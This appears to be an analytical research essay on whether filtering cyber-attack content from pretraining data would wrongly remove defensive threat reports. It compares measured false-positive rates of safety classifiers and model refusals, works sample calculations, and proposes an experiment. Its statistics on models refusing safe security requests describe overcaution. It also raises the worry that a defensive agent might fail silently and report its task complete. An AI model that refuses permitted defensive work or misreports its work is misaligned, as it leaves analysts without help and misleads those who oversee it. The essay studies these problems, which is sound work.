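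| Case | Item flagged | Rate | Model date | Closeness to a threat report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student competition questions | Request | 12.2% | 2024 | Moderate: defenders' short questions |
| Llama Guard 3 on borderline prompts | Request or answer | 2% or 10% | 2024 | Low: short test prompts |
| Llama Guard 3 on dark-web hacking text | Document | Most (default categories) | 2024 | Moderate: same subjects, often in criminals' words |
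| Biology word list | Document | 53% of acceptable test papers, about 7.5% of acceptable web pages | 2025 | None in subject, but the closest in method |
| All use of Claude Fable 5 | Session | Under 5%, including correct flags | June 2026 | Very low: mostly unrelated to security |
| Claude Fable 5 on an old intrusion | Run (one question) | 5.4% | July 2026 | Moderate: the work that precedes a report |
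| GPT-5.6 models on the same intrusion | Run (one question) | 0% | July 2026 | Moderate |
| Hugging Face attack logs | Request | "A large part", no count | July 2026 | High in content, but without a report's explanations |
| Safe requests in *CyberDualEval*, five closed models | Request | 28% to 62% | 2026 | Low: software flaws |

### Why the rates differ

Anthropic's figure of under 5% is a share of all sessions, and the 5.4% that Kassianik and colleagues measured is a share of investigation questions, so neither can be converted into a share of documents.

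The cause of the errors has also changed. In the competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, 2024 models generated most of the refusals themselves. In most of the 2026 cases, a separate classifier did the blocking, and at least in Fable 5's case, the developer had deliberately widened the safety margin. A pretraining filter is also a classifier with an adjustable threshold, so the 2026 cases are probably the better guide to how such a filter might fail.

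A single filter can have several false-positive rates, as the two figures for the biology word list show. When O'Brien and colleagues expanded their set of test papers with web documents the list had already flagged, its precision dropped from 58% to 44%, which implies a third false-positive rate, 69%. A filter for attack techniques could likewise have a low false-positive rate on the web as a whole and a high one on threat reports.

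### Why log analysis passed in one case and not in another

Models refused none of the log-analysis questions in the student competition, and Fable 5 had refusals in only 5 of 93 runs with Splunk logs. Yet safeguards blocked much of the log analysis at Hugging Face. The competition result is the least informative of the three, because the researchers counted a question as log analysis only if it fitted no other task.

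The other two cases are harder to reconcile because both date from July 2026 and involved Fable 5. Anthropic may have adjusted its classifier between the two, but the difference in material seems a better explanation. The Splunk prompts were short and Fable 5 searched the logs very little, whereas Hugging Face submitted real attack commands and payloads in bulk.

The answers differed too. A Splunk question called for a short fact that a program could check, while the Hugging Face responders needed working attack code decoded and explained. Anthropic's classifiers check both prompts and answers, and the Hugging Face work gave them more to react to in each. A researcher could test this by asking a model the same question about the same log entries twice, supplying the entries a few at a time through a search tool and then all at once.

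A threat report is mostly explanatory prose, but it may quote a script or a dozen commands. A filter that scores the whole report would probably give the prose more weight, whereas one that scores short passages might score the script on its own.

### Illustrative calculation 1: one million security documents

Suppose a developer has a million security documents, and 2% of them are hazardous. A filter flags 95% of the hazardous documents and 5% of the acceptable ones, and the developer removes everything it flags. All four numbers are assumptions.

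| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Acceptable | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |

Precision is 19,000 / 68,000, or 28%, so nearly three quarters of the removed documents were acceptable. Acceptable documents outnumber hazardous ones by 49 to 1, so 5% of them is still more documents than 95% of the hazardous ones.

Precision is a poor measure of the damage to the literature, though. If 10% of the documents were hazardous, the same filter would have a precision of 68% but would still remove 5% of the acceptable ones. The false-positive rate is what matters to a threat analyst, and 5% sounds tolerable.

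The filter's 49,000 mistakes would be tolerable if they were spread randomly across the acceptable documents. But suppose threat reports make up a tenth of those documents, or 98,000. (Security reports supplied 13% of the tokens in the collection that Ovadia and colleagues assembled by hand.) If half of the mistakes were threat reports, the filter would remove a quarter of all threat reports, and if all of them were, it would remove half. The overall rate would be 5% in every case, so a developer would have to measure the rate on threat reports separately to notice the difference.

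### Illustrative calculation 2: a report in ten passages

Some filters split a document and remove all of it if any part scores above the threshold, as O'Brien and colleagues did with documents too long for their classifier. Suppose an acceptable 3,000-word report is split into ten passages, and the filter wrongly flags 5% of acceptable passages. If the errors are independent, the report has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of getting through, so the filter removes about 40% of such reports.

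Real errors would be correlated. Passages in one report share a subject and a style, so a filter that wrongly flags one is more likely to wrongly flag the next. The false flags are then concentrated in fewer reports. All three rows below have an average error rate of 5% per passage.

| Error rate per passage | Acceptable reports removed |
|---|---|
| 5% in every report, errors independent | 40% |
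| 32% in the most technical tenth of reports, 2% in the rest, independent within each report | 26% |
| Either every passage in a report triggers a flag or none does | 5% |

However, correlation doesn't necessarily help analysts. In the middle row, the filter removes 18% of the ordinary reports and 98% of the technical ones. Campbell and colleagues found some sign of such clustering in refusals, but this is weak evidence here because they studied short questions.

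The loss depends heavily on passage size. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used could process 8,192 tokens at once, so an average threat report would count as one passage and the loss would stay at 5%. A 42-page report might fill four passages, which would raise the loss to 19% if errors are independent. Long reports would therefore be at greater risk than short ones, even if each page looked equally harmless.

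To keep passages short and limit the loss to 5%, a developer would need an error rate of about 0.5% per passage. The developer could instead remove a report only if at least two of its ten passages trigger a flag. That cuts the loss from 40% to 9%, but it lets through an attack manual whose dangerous part fits into one passage.

### Illustrative calculation 3: the range of measured rates

The next table applies rates from the cases to the same million documents, with recall still at 95%. The last column treats each rate as an error rate per passage and assumes errors are independent across passages, so its figures are high-end estimates.

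| False-positive rate | A case with about this rate | Acceptable documents removed | Precision | Ten-passage reports removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Llama Guard 3, answers only | 19,600 | 49% | 18% |
| 5% | Claude Fable 5 on investigations | 49,000 | 28% | 40% |
| 10% | Llama Guard 3, prompts and answers | 98,000 | 16% | 65% |
| 28% | Lowest of the five closed models in *CyberDualEval* | 274,400 | 6% | 96% |
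| 53% | Biology word list on test papers | 519,400 | 4% | Over 99% |

The range is so wide that the measured cases barely narrow down the answer. Including the GPT-5.6 models would extend it down to zero, although 93 runs without a refusal are also consistent with a rate of about 3%.

Holding recall at 95% overstates the precision in some of the rows. Llama Guard 3 reduced the number of attack requests that two Llama 3 models complied with by only 50% and 54%, at the setting with 10% false refusals. A filter that caught half of the hazardous documents and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would remove 10,000 hazardous documents and 98,000 acceptable ones, a precision of 9%.

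Developers can lower their false-positive rates over time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update two months after launch cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Cyber false positives then fell by a reported 60% with Fable 5.1. A document filter that removes 49,000 acceptable documents at a 5% false-positive rate would remove 19,600 if that rate fell by 60%, and 7,350 if it fell by 85%. It is unclear whether such a filter would improve as quickly, because Anthropic can count fallbacks in live traffic, while someone has to look for a pretraining filter's mistakes.

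### Why deployed rates may understate the loss

The most favourable figures come from cases where the model was told the purpose of the work. Fable 5 refused every hacking challenge but very few investigation questions, and the clearest difference between them was the task in the prompt. A document in a training set comes without a task, and a pretraining filter can't check a reader's identity or assign them an access tier.

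A false positive on a live request is also easier to recover from, because the user usually notices and can rephrase or switch models. Campbell and colleagues worry that a defensive agent might fail silently after a refusal while reporting that its task is complete. A model that never learned about a group's methods could fail similarly, by giving a vague or outdated answer with no hint that anything is missing.

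Developers also have a reason to set a lower threshold before training than after it. Rathi and Radford point out that models may learn from a few mislabelled examples, which makes each missed document more harmful. There are also no customers at that stage to complain about false positives.

Finally, the mistakes would probably occur mainly in the most technical reports, for the reasons behind the middle row of the second calculation. This seems to me the most serious concern, because an average rate doesn't show it at all.

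### Why deployed rates may overstate the loss

Refusals and blocks depend largely on what a user asks the model to do, and a threat report contains no request. The 28% to 62% rates in *CyberDualEval*, for instance, cover requests to write demonstrations of software flaws, and a classifier can flag such a request without flagging an article on the same flaw.

A developer can also train a filter with threat reports labeled as acceptable, as O'Brien and colleagues did with hacking text for their biology classifier. A cyber filter would need finer labels, but the method is the same. Written instructions can help too, as they did when Bossi and colleagues sorted dark-web documents.

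A vendor's findings may also reappear in news stories, government alerts and ATT&CK. If five documents contain a fact and a filter removes each with an independent probability of 40%, the chance of losing all five is about 1%. A model may also need very little text to learn something. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, and it picked up basic French from short phrases quoted in them. Repetition protects well-known techniques much better than it protects a small intrusion that one company described once. It also helps less when the five documents quote the same command, because the filter may then flag all of them.

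An analyst can recover some of the loss by giving the model the report at run time. O'Brien and colleagues showed that this works for filtered models. But when they added circuit breaking, a later training step that disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, the filtered models resisted answering biology questions even with the answer in the prompt. A developer worried enough to filter cyber text might also add circuit breaking, or a live classifier that blocks the report when the analyst pastes it in.

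A filter would probably do little harm to a model's knowledge of common techniques but much more to its knowledge of particular groups, rare malware and recent campaigns. Analysts can look up a missing report if they know it exists. They lose more when they need the model to match an unfamiliar trace to something similar in a report they have never read.

### The case for filtering anyway

Supporters of filtering can accept these losses and still argue that the alternatives are worse. Rathi and Radford write that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it, because users can get around later safeguards with jailbreaks or further training. For an open-weight model the problem is permanent, since the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Filtering also became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew.

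Public security writing sometimes helps attackers. Anthropic notes that they can build exploits from vulnerability reports or by studying a patch. The false positives may be temporary. O'Brien and colleagues regard classification errors as a solvable engineering problem rather than an inherent limit of filtering.

The best argument against filtering training data is that it may not remove the main source of risk. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that the main cyber risk comes from general reasoning and programming skill, which a model keeps even if a developer deletes every exploit from its training data. Many targets are obscure programs that never appeared in that data, and an agent with a search tool can look up what it lacks. A filter also has to catch nearly everything, because attackers can fail often and keep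 trying.

The results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that this reply applies more strongly to finding flaws than to exploiting them, which leaves a reasonable case for removing working exploit code. The case for removing threat reports is much weaker, because most of their text describes what an attacker did to a victim, and it is hard to see how losing that text would hinder other attackers.

### The case for teaching models how attacks work

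Zhuo and colleagues go further and argue that defenders need models with offensive skills because AI lowers the cost of attacks. Building a sophisticated exploit used to take scarce experts, so attackers saved such work for valuable targets. AI agents can try thousands of targets cheaply, so an attacker profits even if most attempts fail. Defenders who only look for flaws will struggle to predict which ones attackers will use and how. Security teams have long attacked their own systems to find out, and Zhuo and colleagues want AI agents to do the same at scale.

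They propose to keep these agents inside audited test networks and transfer the agents' findings to separate models that can only defend. On this view, filtering out accounts of real attacks would deprive defenders of the material they use to learn to predict the next attack.

The strongest objection comes from the same paper's discussion of access controls, where Zhuo and colleagues warn that restricted models can leak and that others can replicate them. Their own offensive agents would face that risk, and a leaked agent would be more dangerous if it had been trained to attack. They could answer that capable attackers will build such agents anyway, so a leak would add little. But the further ahead the defenders' agents are, the more a leak would matter.

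The proposal is also compatible with filtering threat reports out of public models, as long as vetted defenders get a model with full knowledge. It therefore supports keeping the reports in some models more clearly than it supports keeping them in all models.

A more modest argument rests on the tradition of public disclosure. Anthropic cites a long-held view in the security community, shared by the US government, that published vulnerability reports help defenders more than attackers. The case for publishing threat reports should be stronger, since they describe attacks that have already happened. But this view formed when turning a report into an attack took skilled labour. Models that can do that work quickly may shift the advantage towards attackers, at least for reports with enough detail to rebuild the original attacker's tools.

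### The missing experiment

Much of this disagreement is empirical, and an experiment in two stages could settle a good part of it.

The first stage needs no model training. Researchers would collect threat reports and attack manuals on the same techniques, from many publishers, and have several security experts label each passage. The experts should record both purpose and content, because a single label would not capture that a report is defensive and also contains working malware. AnnoCTR, the collection from which Bossi and colleagues took 105 vendor reports, already has expert ATT&CK labels and would be a good start, but it is too small on its own. If a filter flagged 5 of 105 acceptable reports, its true false positive rate could be from about 2% to 11%. Estimating a 5% rate to within one percentage point would take around 1,800 acceptable reports.

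The researchers would then run candidate filters on the collection: a word list, a classifier for whole documents, one for short passages, a token filter, and a general-purpose model with written instructions. To make the comparison fair, they would set each threshold so that every filter catches the same share of the manuals. They should publish false-positive rates by length and technical detail as well as overall. These results would be enough to replace the borrowed rates in all three calculations.

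In the training stage, researchers would train models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text. They would also need a control model trained on data from which the same amount of security text had been removed at random. Without it, nobody could tell whether a drop in performance came from losing the most technical reports or just from having less security text. Several runs of each kind would help separate real effects from chance.

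The cost looks manageable for a large laboratory or a government institute. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models in about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. A $476,000 computing contract covered all their pretraining runs. Labels would add a good deal to the cost, since the datasets and tests that supplied their biology examples cost over $200,000 to make.

Models of that size may be too weak to investigate an intrusion alone, so the defensive tests should start with narrower tasks. A model could identify techniques in new reports, link traces to known groups and interpret short extracts from logs, first from memory and then with a relevant report in the prompt. The gap between the two scores would show how much supplying reports at run time helps. Stronger models could go on to full investigations. Splunk has published two later competition datasets,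 which have 51 and 58 questions by Kassianik and colleagues' count. Researchers who control the training text could remove the published solutions from it.

The same models would also need tests of attack skills, such as writing exploits, and a round of refusal training followed by a count of false refusals. If the filtered models did no worse at defence than the random control, the loss of reports would matter little in practice. If they did worse at defence but about as well at attack, that kind of filter would be hard to justify. If they did worse at both, developers would face a trade-off, but they would know its size.
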